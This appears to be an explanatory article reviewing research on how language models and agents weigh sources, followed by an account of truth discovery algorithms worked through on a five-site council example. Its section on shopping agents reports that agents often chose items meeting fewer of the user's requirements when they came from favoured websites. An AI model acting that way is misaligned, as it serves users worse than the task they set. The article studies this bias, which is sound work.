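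Asking the model which of two sources is more credible would be much quicker. Schuster and colleagues did this for 15 pairs of source types in all 13 models, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, or about one in five, a significant preference reversed. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people's claims over old people's when choosing an answer, but rated old people as more credible when asked.

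The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. An auditor who relied on asking the models directly would therefore get rankings that were more consistent across models than their actual choices, and sometimes in the reverse order.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a related gap in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure. One source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the exact flaw at least 95 percent of the time. When they had to combine all four sources, impossible statistics of three kinds, including this one, increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as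 valid ones did. Opus 4.5 questioned the narrow margin in its written reasoning 15 percent of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the source. A model's ability to criticise a source is therefore poor evidence that it will discount the source.

### Real outlets with their names exchanged

Tests with invented sources can show which types of source a model prefers, but users also need to know how models treat real ones. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They gave each model two versions of the same content, labelled with different source names, and asked it to choose the better one. The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

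Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time in health and medicine, but only 19 percent in computer vision. Others depended, less sensibly, on how the source was named. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons under its full name and in 53 percent under its X handle, @apfactcheck, which suggests that it often failed to connect the two.

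Khan and colleagues also collected real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports side by side. The models had to choose the article with the best journalistic standards. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped the names without changing the articles.

Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this preference. When the names were swapped, many choices followed the names, with right-leaning articles doing better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The choices of smaller models from the same developers changed much less. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets and consider only the article had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

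The swap shows that the names influenced the choice, but it doesn't show that their influence was a mistake. An outlet's reputation can be evidence of fact-checking that a reader can't see in the article, and the models had no way to detect that the names were false. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

### Agents that choose from live search results

An agent that shops or books for a user chooses among items instead of claims, but source names can affect its choice in the same way. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers and let them search the web. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list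 so every result appeared once in each position.

Some websites compete with stronger rivals than others, so a simple selection rate would be misleading. Song and colleagues instead estimated a rating β for each website from all the comparisons, much as chess ratings take account of the opponents. They converted the rating into a preference score:

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

The score is the expected difference in selection rate between the website and an average one. The parameter ν allows for ties. If ν were 2, for example, a website with a rating of 0.5 would have a score of about 0.12, so the agent would select its items about 12 percentage points more often than an average website's.

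Every agent favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the agents largely agreed on which ones. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the median agent chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. It did so 2 percent of the time when the websites were the other way round, and 19 percent of the time when both were neutral.

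The 68 percent probably overstates the influence of the name, because the items may have differed in ways the list of requirements missed. Hiding the web addresses and names weakened the preferences by about 6 points in each direction. A swap test gave more direct evidence, with the same item doing better under a preferred website's name for every model in every area. The differences ranged from 2.5 to 65 points, although a few of the smallest could be due to chance.

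Song and colleagues also showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three models to choose the product that better met a request, and labelled each product with the name of an invented shop. If one shop had the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time even when both products were equally good. If each shop had the better product half the time, no preference appeared. Training on balanced examples also reduced an existing preference for Amazon over three rivals, from 54–63 percent of choices to 50–52 percent.

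When a result did not state a price, agents also sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop usually has low prices. Adding the same price to both results reduced the preferred shop's share by 3 to 28 points in the five models tested. Telling the agents that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the share by 7 to 23 points. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that their prompt against bias did little, but asking GPT-4.1 Nano to choose an Amazon seller by price raised how often it chose the cheapest from 48 to 70 percent. Supplying the missing fact or naming the criterion that matters will probably work better than telling a model to ignore the source.

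### Fiction against an encyclopedia

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested leading models of the time on sources that clearly differ in reliability, such as newspapers and fan fiction. They invented agencies, crimes and natural disasters and had GPT-4o write about them in the styles of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document had a matching web address or an unknown source, and the prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

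The error rates for fan fiction varied enormously with the task:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fan fiction answers the question, so the model should abstain | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Britannica and fan fiction give different answers | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| The model writes a summary and should use only Britannica | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, almost always chose Britannica over fan fiction when the two conflicted. But it repeated the fan fiction's claims almost every time fan fiction was the only source, and in about half its summaries. So o3 could rank the two sources correctly and still give fan fiction far too much weight.

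All the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a warning that a fan fiction document was not factual, but its summary still included a grant programme from that story.

These models are more than a year old, so their error rates don't describe current models. The documents differed in style as well as source, which may have made the better source easier to recognise. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict task with real articles from Reuters and from unreliable news sites, which look more alike, and inserted contradictory details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8 percent, compared with an average of 20.3 percent on the invented documents.

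### Prior knowledge or bias

When two claims are equally plausible and no other evidence is available, it is reasonable to consider the type of source. A civil registry probably records birthdays more accurately than an anonymous account. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account. They also mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

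A source's reliability depends on the subject. A town council's website is a good source for the council's total budget but a worse one for whether the council broke its own rules, because the council has an interest in the answer. A model that preferred the website equally on both questions would be judging it by its status instead of its reliability.

A reasonable preference should also give way to better evidence. A shop's reputation is useful when the agent can't see the price, but much less useful when the result shows that the product fails a requirement. Song and colleagues' training experiment shows how a fair generalisation can become a bias. The invented shop had the better product in most of the training examples, but the models still favoured it when the products were equally good.

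A model's preference can be in the right direction but too strong or too weak. Neither the invented conflicts nor the AllSides articles have correct answers to check against, so a tester who wants to judge the strength needs labelled questions and an estimate of each source's reliability on them. The tester also needs to check separately whether the model responds when a source's record changes, because Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found that models can recognise the source with the better record without using it in their answers.

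### Controls for a preference test

A test of source preferences needs at least these four controls:

- Use every order of the documents, or rotate them if there are many. This still matters in newer models. Changing the order of the text moved choices by 44 points in Qwen3.5-27B and by 39 points in the opposite direction in InternVL3.5-14B, according to Zhang and colleagues, but by only 0.2 points in GPT-6 Sol.
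- Vary the wording of the prompt, and keep the documents' style and language the same. When Schuster and colleagues changed their prompt in three ways, the overall ranking of sources survived, but only 8 to 12 of the 13 models kept exactly the same ranking each time. Language can also look like a source preference, because models favour the document in the language of the question when documents conflict (*Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested this in five languages besides English).
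- Begin with facts the model can't know, and check that it finds both answers about equally plausible when no source is named. Schuster and colleagues also checked that the models could tell an invented newspaper from an invented agency, since a model that doesn't recognise a source can't show a preference for it. Real names can come afterwards, in several forms, such as the outlet's full name and its web address.
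- Let the model abstain, and count abstentions separately from wrong answers. In the test with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, and when asked to explain, it usually described Reuters as the more trustworthy source. The tester should also record whether the model mentions the disagreement, which *Hidden Commitment* (2026) treats as a separate step from choosing a source.

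## Testing whether a model uses a source's track record

A source's track record usually predicts its accuracy better than its type does. Suppose a tester writes a prompt in which S1 was right about seven of the last eight council decisions and S3 about four, and the two sites now disagree about whether the council sold the car park. The tester can ask a model which site has the better record and whether the council sold the car park. Many models correctly name S1 but give the same answer about the car park after the tester swaps the two records.

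A test has to measure separately whether the model can identify the source with the better track record and how much the track record changes its answer.

### Swapping two histories

Zhang and colleagues tested whether 13 models use a source's track record, using 500 fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. One observer then reports that it was in the upper cabinet at 12:00, and another reports that it was in the lower one. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The prompt also gives the verified results of eight earlier reports by each observer. One was right seven times and the other four.

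The researchers then swapped the two histories and left everything else unchanged. They asked about the better record and about the binder in separate requests, so that naming the better observer could not prompt the model to follow that observer. If A and B are the two possible answers, the effect of the swap is

swap effect = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

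For example, a model might choose B in 246 of 300 scenarios (82%) when B's source has the better record, and in 147 (49%) when A's source does. Its swap effect is 82 − 49 = 33 percentage points. A model that always follows the better record has an effect of 100 points.

These are some of the results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect (points) |
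|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

The models were almost equally good at recognising the better record, but they differed in how much it influenced their choices. The swap changed none of Qwen3.8-27B's choices and all of GPT-6 Sol's. An ordinary accuracy test would not show this difference, because all six models were at least 96 percent accurate once the prompt included a trusted record for 14:00.

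A model with a small swap effect may still use other kinds of evidence. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate original observations or from the same one.

Recognition was also less precise than the table suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B chose the option that their records were equal in only 0.3 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Sol chose it in 99 percent. In a further test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both observers' exact scores correctly in 36 percent of cases. A model that can rank two records may still be unable to measure the difference between them, so a tester should include equal records and ask for the counts.

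### How large the effect should be

The scenarios don't include the binder's true location at 14:00, so nobody can mark these choices right or wrong. The log-odds formula shows roughly what a reasonable reader would do. If the track records are taken at face value, the better observer has a reliability of 7/8 and a weight of ln 7, or 1.95, while the other has a reliability of 1/2 and a weight of 0. If both locations were equally likely beforehand, the better observer's answer has an 87.5 percent probability of being correct. A reader who must choose should therefore follow the better observer every time, which gives a swap effect of 100.

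But the record from 10:00 may make one location more likely. Suppose it lists the binder in the upper cabinet, and nine binders in ten stay where they are. The odds are then 9 to 1 for the upper cabinet before either observer reports. If the better observer says that the binder is now in the lower cabinet, the odds fall to 9 to 7. The upper cabinet is still the better choice, so a swap effect of zero is reasonable. The observers' evidence in this test also lacked part of the binder's identifier, which is another reason to discount both reports.

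A model that always follows the source with the better record would still show an effect of 100 if the records were as close as five and four out of eight, when it should be much less sure. A forced choice shows which answer the model favours but not how strongly, so a tester who can read the model's probabilities should use them.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used a test in which the effect does have a correct size. They gave small Qwen and Gemma models exam questions with four options, and stated that a predictor with accuracy r had picked one of them. If the predictor's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the pick should change that option's log-odds by

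ln(3r / (1 − r))

At 70 percent accuracy, the change is 1.95. At 25 percent, the change is zero because the predictor is guessing, and below that its pick is evidence against the option. But both models moved substantially towards the picked option even when the prompt gave the predictor an accuracy of 25 percent or zero. They could treat a hint as negative evidence, since they moved away from an option when the prompt said "the answer is not (X)". In a related test, warning the models not to trust a quoted excerpt weakened its influence but didn't remove it. These models have only about 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

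A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the probabilities it assigns to answers. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a more reputable source, but their accuracy did not always improve.

The length of a record should also matter. A site that was right 7 times out of 8 has the same success rate as one that was right 70 times out of 80, but two new mistakes should lower the estimated reliability of the first site more. A common estimate of reliability is (number right + 1) / (number checked + 2). After two mistakes, it falls from 0.80 to 0.67 for the first site and from 0.87 to 0.85 for the second.

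Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure how much weight models give past evidence. They gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters the results of 64 tosses, either written out in order or as total heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and calculated how many new tosses the old results counted for in each model's answer. The correct number is 64, but the models' numbers ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out and from 9 to 151 when the prompt gave totals. The largest models came no closer than the smallest, but when models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67. If models treat source records like coin tosses, which the experiment didn't test, they could give a site different weight depending on how the prompt formats its track record. A tester can check this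 by adding a few new results for the site and seeing how much the answer changes.

### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues also tried to increase the influence of the histories without adding any new evidence. They inserted different kinds of text just before the final question and measured the swap effect again on all 500 scenarios:

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
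|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text, about as long as the structured record | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The structured record and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made a clear difference in the two larger models, and the irrelevant text shows that prompt length alone didn't cause this. Organising the facts by source added little or nothing. The weighting principle added another 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. The principle, which didn't recommend either answer, was an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events, and not to decide by text order alone.

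The 9B model's choices hardly depended on the histories in any version. The principle did make it respond more to whether two reports had separate origins, and that effect rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Qwen3.8-27B was not part of this experiment, but in an earlier test its swap effect stayed at 0.0 even when the prompt included the exact scores. Adding the scores raised Qwen3.5-27B's effect from 0.3 to 21.7. Developers who rely on such a prompt should therefore repeat the test whenever they change models, including when they upgrade within the same family.

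The interventions also had unintended effects. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the principle to the structured record reduced the response to the time of an event by 11.8 points. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it, but those questions don't test whether choices improved in the unsettled cases. The experiment shows that a prompt can make a source's track record affect a model's choices. Whether an effect of 64 points is better than an effect of 1 point depends on how good the records are and what other evidence is available.

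### Noticing a flaw and following the source anyway

A source's influence on a model can also fail to match what the model recognizes about the source when the evidence is in the source's current claim, as in the workplace chats that Pradhan and Goley used. The chats were about customer retention, advertising returns and the spread of a disease. The source under test was an analyst, whose estimate competed with those of a senior colleague, an outside institution and a third party. The researchers varied the analyst's support for the estimate: none, a sound method, a sound method with valid or impossible statistics, or irrelevant jargon. They ran over a million trials on three Claude 4.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4.

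They measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The influence is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one chat, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent on average, while the analyst put it at 49 percent with an impossibly narrow margin. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the margin as suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight, and its final estimate was 52 to 55 percent. An estimate of 55 percent corresponds to an influence of 0.82.

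Every model could find this flaw in isolation, but the five with visible reasoning questioned the margin in only 12 to 29 percent of the chats. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48 to 77 percent of the time. When asked which source was most credible, without being asked for a number, the models chose an analyst with impossible statistics 76 to 100 percent of the time. They chose an analyst with no supporting evidence 7 to 36 percent of the time.

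Overall, impossible statistics had about 74 percent of the effect of valid ones, but this figure combines three flaws that were not equally easy to spot. The flaw in the retention chats was the easiest, and three models discounted it. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about the same share of the total influence with the impossible margin as with no statistics. In the advertising chats, the models failed partly because they didn't recognise the flaw, which they found at most 23 percent of the time even in isolation. The disease chats are the best evidence that models can recognise a flaw and still not discount it. Opus 4.5 identified the impossible correlation in 96 percent of isolated reviews, but in the chats it gave the analyst 84 percent of the influence with that correlation and 75 percent with a valid one.

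The researchers also tried prompts that asked for verification, including a checklist of the exact kinds of error to look for. They concluded that these prompts made models discount all statistics, including valid ones, but their figures are a little more encouraging. With the checklist, the gap between the analyst's influence when the statistics were valid and when they were impossible widened in all six models. For GPT-5.4, that influence fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, and only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. However, Opus 4.5 also gave valid statistics much less weight, and a real user would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

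Some chats included remarks about a source's interests or past performance, for example that a surveillance network had missed the start of the last outbreak by two weeks. These remarks changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a sound method and valid statistics. The average includes both favourable and unfavourable remarks, so opposite effects may have cancelled out.

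### When the model already has an answer

The binder scenarios are fictional, so a model has no earlier knowledge of the answer. In practice it often does, and this changes the effect of a source with a fixed track record. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied the effect in 12 models and eight subject areas, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. They measured how probable the model found each answer before and after it received a suggestion, and described the change as

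final log-odds = k × initial log-odds + shift from the source

A rational reader has k = 1, because new evidence does not justify discounting what the reader already knew. In arithmetic, k was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested.

This can change the model's answer. Suppose a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct result is 127. If the model initially assigns 127 eight times the probability of 137, and the calculator is right four times out of five, the odds should become 2 to 1 in favour of 127 (assuming these are the only two possibilities). With k = 0.4, the initial odds shrink from 8 to about 2.3, and the model favours 137 by 1.7 to 1. A tester who saw only the final answer might wrongly conclude that the model gives the calculator too much weight, when the error comes from giving its own initial answer too little.

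A model is especially likely to accept a wrong suggestion that matches its own typical mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted wrong suggestions 65.4 percent of the time when they matched the mistake it made most often, compared with 6.4 percent for comparable wrong numbers. Two sources with the same error rate can therefore mislead a model to different degrees, depending on whether their errors match the model's.

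The same kind of wrong suggestion can also help a weak model and harm a strong one. On problems the models could almost never solve, a wrong number close to the truth raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. On problems they usually solved, it lowered the rate from 76.3 to 22.4 percent. Kawada and Kellis derived the reliability a source needs before it is worth consulting:

(accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong suggestion) / (accuracy after a correct suggestion − accuracy after a wrong suggestion)

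If a correct suggestion raised accuracy to 95 percent on the easier problems, the source would have to be right at least 74 percent of the time. No single cut-off for a source's track record can suit both the easier and the harder problems.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models usually adopted suggested solutions that they had rejected when asked to check them. In logic puzzles, the models had to assign true or false to each variable so that a list of conditions held. When asked to check invalid solutions, and given room to work through the problem, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90 percent of them. When the same solutions arrived as suggestions, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid solutions after rejecting them all.

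The models checked and answered in separate requests, so a model did not have its earlier verdict in the prompt when it answered. Many models also did very little working before they answered. On a set of physics and molecular biology problems, ten of the 12 models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. Gemma-4-31B worked for longer, and on some of these problems it adopted wrong suggestions in 45 percent of the shortest third of its attempts, compared with 21 percent of the longest third. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from models not checking at all, although the workplace chats show that checking isn't always enough.

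### Interpreting the results

| Result | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't identify the better record | The swap effect can't yet show how the model uses records | State the scores plainly and repeat the test |
| It identifies the record, but the swap has almost no effect | The record doesn't affect the answer in this prompt | Check whether other evidence already settles the answer, then restate the record and add a weighting principle |
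| The swap has a moderate effect | The record competes with other evidence | Vary the record in steps and compare the model's probabilities with the log-odds formula |
| The swap reverses almost every choice | The record decides the answer | Use nearly equal records, and add strong evidence against the better source |
| A source with chance-level accuracy still attracts the model | The model follows suggestions regardless of reliability | Try sources below chance level and suggestions with no source |
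| The model finds a flaw in isolation but still follows the source | Its ability to find flaws doesn't protect the answer | Put the result of the check in the prompt and see whether the answer changes |

A swap effect can also rise because a model has become easier to persuade in general. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends labelling which source should prevail in each test case, and matching cases where the model should change its answer with cases where it shouldn't. Suppose a new prompt raises the rate of justified changes from 50 to 90 percent. If unjustified changes stay at 10 percent, the model has become better at using the record, but if they rise to 80 percent, it is mostly following whatever source it reads.

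## Estimating reliability from patterns of agreement

In the tests of track records, the prompt told the model how often each source had been right. Usually nobody has checked, and the only evidence is a table of conflicting claims. Truth discovery algorithms build a track record from that table by using their own current answers in place of the missing correct ones. Li and colleagues, in their survey of the field, reduce most of the methods to the same loop:

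1. Give each source a starting weight, usually the same for all.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Compare each source's claims with these answers and adjust its weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers or the weights stop changing.

### Solving the five-site example

With equal weights, step 2 is majority vote, so the loop starts with yes on questions 1 to 6 and a wrong no on question 7. S1 and S2 agree with six of these seven answers. S3, S4 and S5 agree with five each, because each of them lost two votes but won question 7. The usual estimate of a track record, with agreements in place of right answers, is

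reliability = (agreements + 1) / (questions + 2)

and the log-odds formula turns it into a weight.

| Answers used for scoring | Reliability of S1 and S2 | Reliability of S3, S4 and S5 | Weight for yes on question 7 | Weight for no on question 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7/9 | 6/9 | 2.51 | 2.08 |
| Yes on every question | 8/9 | 5/9 | 4.16 | 0.67 |

After one round, the answer to question 7 changes to yes. The second round changes no answers, so the loop stops with a probability of 0.97 for yes. That is close to the 0.96 calculated from the known reliabilities, although the algorithm was not given any correct answers. The added 1 and 2 keep the weights finite.

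The correction depends on S1 and S2 each agreeing with the majority just once more than the other sites did. If S1 had mistakenly printed no on question 5, the majority answers would be the same, but S1's score would fall to 6/9. On question 7, no would then win by 2.08 to 1.95, and the loop would stop with the wrong answer.

### Partial credit and the Dawid–Skene model

This version of the loop is simplified because it makes hard assignments. After the first round, yes on question 7 has a probability of only 0.60, but the loop scores the sources as if yes were certain. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the method Dawid and Skene used, gives partial credit instead. The expectation step calculates the probability of each possible answer from the current reliabilities. The maximisation step re-estimates each source's reliability as the average probability of its claims. On question 7, a site that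 printed yes gets 0.60 of an agreement, and a site that printed no gets 0.40.

With partial credit and the same added 1 and 2, the probability of yes on question 7 rises from 0.60 to 0.87, then 0.94, and levels off at about 0.96. If S1 makes the extra mistake on question 5, partial credit still changes the answer to question 7 to yes, but it gets question 5 wrong. Seven questions are too few to separate the sites reliably.

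EM looks for the reliabilities that make the observed claims most probable. With one reliability per source, and yes and no equally likely beforehand, the probability of the whole table is the product, over all questions, of

½ × P(claims if the answer is yes) + ½ × P(claims if the answer is no)

A source with reliability r contributes a factor of r if its claim matches the assumed answer and 1 − r if it doesn't. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) call this version, with one reliability per source, ZC in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*. Each round of EM makes the observed claims at least as probable under the model as before, but EM can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

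The full Dawid–Skene model replaces r with a table of error rates for each source. An entry π(j, k) is the probability that the source answers k when the true answer is j. The maximisation step estimates it as

π(j, k) = expected number of questions with true answer j on which the source said k / expected number of questions with true answer j

Two rates per source describe a careless site better than one, but estimating them takes more evidence. If the full model starts from majority vote with nothing added to the counts, it converges on "no" for question 7, with a probability of 0.69. In this solution, question 7 is the only one whose true answer is "no", and S1 and S2 print "yes" whatever the true answer is, which is consistent with the table. One remedy is to add prior counts to every entry, as an extension of the model called LFC does. LFC performed about as well as the original model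 in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

Both versions assume that sources err independently and that every question is equally hard. Another method, GLAD, gives each question an ease parameter d and sets the probability of a correct answer to 1/(1 + exp(−d × q)), where q is the source's quality.

### TruthFinder and CRH

TruthFinder starts from the chance that every source behind a claim is wrong. If source s has a trustworthiness score T, this chance is the product of the values of 1 − T over the sources that make the claim, and its negative logarithm is the claim's score:

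score of a claim = −Σ ln(1 − T)

Similar claims then add part of their scores to each other, so a height of 29,035 feet lends some support to 29,029. A logistic function converts the adjusted score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × adjusted score))

Each source's new T is the average confidence of its claims. The factor γ is meant to dampen the confidence when similar sources are not independent.

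A no does not count directly against a yes here, so contradictory claims can both have high confidence. The damping factor γ can also change the answer. If yes and no are treated as unrelated claims in the council example, the answer to question 7 changes to yes at γ = 1 but stays no at γ = 0.1. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, chose 0.1 after finding that γ made no significant difference on a collection of book data, but the council example suggests that it may matter on other data.

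A related family of Bayesian methods, which includes AccuPr, makes the answers to a question compete. If a question has n possible wrong answers, all equally likely, a source of reliability r gets the weight

ln(nr / (1 − r))

A yes/no question has only one possible wrong answer (n = 1), so a source that is right 30 percent of the time has a negative weight. With 100 possible wrong answers, the same source has a weight of 3.76, because two such sources will rarely make the same mistake. The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely fails when one of them is popular, so the PopAccu variant estimates the popularity of wrong answers from the data.

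CRH (short for conflict resolution on heterogeneous data) uses no probabilities. It chooses the answers and weights that minimise

Σ over sources of (source weight × total distance between the source's claims and the chosen answers)

The distance can be 0 or 1 for categories and the squared difference for numbers, so CRH can score a source on both kinds of answer. The method assumes that these distances are comparable across questions and that a source deserves the same weight on all of them.

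Setting every weight to zero would minimise the sum, so the weights also need a constraint. One option requires the values of exp(−weight) to add up to 1, which gives each source the weight −ln(its distance / total distance of all sources). After majority vote, S1 and S2 have one error each and the other sites have two, so the weights are ln 8 and ln 4. On question 7, two votes of ln 8 tie with three votes of ln 4. Zheng and colleagues test a version called PM, which divides by the largest distance instead of the total. The three weaker sites then get zero weight, and yes wins. Both formulas follow the same principle, but the choice between them can change the answer.

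### Lists, omissions and false entries

All these methods look for a single true answer, but some questions, such as who wrote a book or which councillors voted for the budget, can have several. A site may leave out a name or add a wrong one, and a single reliability figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

The Latent Truth Model treats each name as a separate true-or-false question and gives each source two rates. Sensitivity is the probability that the source lists a name that belongs, and specificity is the probability that it leaves out a name that doesn't. Listing a name multiplies the odds that it belongs by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and omitting it multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A site with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95 omits half the names that belong but lists only 5% of those that don't. If it lists a councillor, the odds rise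 tenfold, but if it omits the councillor, they fall by only about half.

*A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) introduced the model with a prior expectation that omissions are common and false entries are uncommon. Users can replace this with their own prior beliefs, including beliefs about a particular source. The algorithm starts with random true/false labels, repeatedly redraws each label given all the others, and then averages the draws. Its results therefore vary from run to run, and Waguih and Berti-Équille needed 100 runs to get a stable average.

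In a test on lists of book authors, the Latent Truth Model found more of the correct names than majority vote but also accepted more false ones. Majority vote had a precision of 98.0 percent (the share of accepted names that were correct) and a recall of 79.8 percent (the share of correct names that it accepted). The Latent Truth Model had a precision of 85.5 percent and a recall of 98.4 percent. A library that wants complete records might therefore prefer the Latent Truth Model, while a court that wants no false names might prefer majority vote.

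A method that judges every name separately can also accept too many. *Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which three sources list ice hockey equipment. Two sources support "helmet" and two support "stick", both correct, while "boots" and "skis" have one each. A single-truth method gives helmet and stick 0.47 each, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. A multi-truth method gives them 0.63 each but also gives boots and skis 0.54 each, so it accepts all four. The hybrid method accepts one answer at a time and estimates after each whether any more remain. It gives the correct items 0.92 each and the wrong ones 0.08.

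### Reliability that changes with subject and time

Most of the methods give a source the same reliability on every subject. Lin and Chen's *Domain-Aware Multi-Truth Discovery from Conflicting Sources* introduced DART, an algorithm that estimates reliability separately for each domain and allows several true answers. DART can therefore rate a bookshop as reliable on horror novels but unreliable on history books.

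The simplest way to add domains to the five-site loop is to count agreements and questions separately for each subject, but this leaves a smaller sample for every estimate. If four of the seven questions were about the budget and three about planning, a site with a perfect record would score 5/6 on the budget and 4/5 on planning, while a site that got one question wrong in each would score 4/6 and 3/5.

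Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, found large differences in accuracy within individual sources. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011, and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. FlightAware often gave the wrong scheduled arrival time, although it gave the correct departure time for the flight in the paper's example. Bloomberg matched the reference answers on only 83 percent of its stock figures, probably because it defined quantities such as earnings per share differently. A low score can therefore reflect differences in definition as well as errors.

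Most sites' accuracy was fairly steady over the month, with an average standard deviation of 6 percentage points for stocks and 5 for flights. But one stock site had stopped updating its figures on 1 June, and its accuracy was 6 percent. A reliability estimated in May would have been useless in July. An algorithm that pools all dates would also react slowly, because the site's earlier correct answers would keep its estimated reliability high. Counting only recent questions solves this, but again leaves fewer questions to estimate from.

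### How agreement can mislead

Suppose the three weaker council sites make the same three mistakes, on questions 5, 6 and 7. Each is still right four times out of seven, but now the majority is wrong on three questions and the weaker sites agree with it every time. They score 8/9 and S1 and S2 score 5/9, when the correct scores are the other way round. On question 7, "no" wins by 6.24 to 0.45 and has a probability of 0.997. Repeating the loop changes nothing, because the wrong answers and the wrong scores reinforce each other. Two shared mistakes per site would be enough to cause this. The original example worked because the weaker sites shared only one mistake, and their other errors went against the majority and lowered their scores.

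Waguih and Berti-Équille found the same failure in simulations with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. When 80 percent of the sources were always wrong and the claims on each question took only a few distinct values, most methods had precision between 10 and 40 percent. Precision improved as the number of distinct values grew, because the wrong sources then contradicted each other more often.

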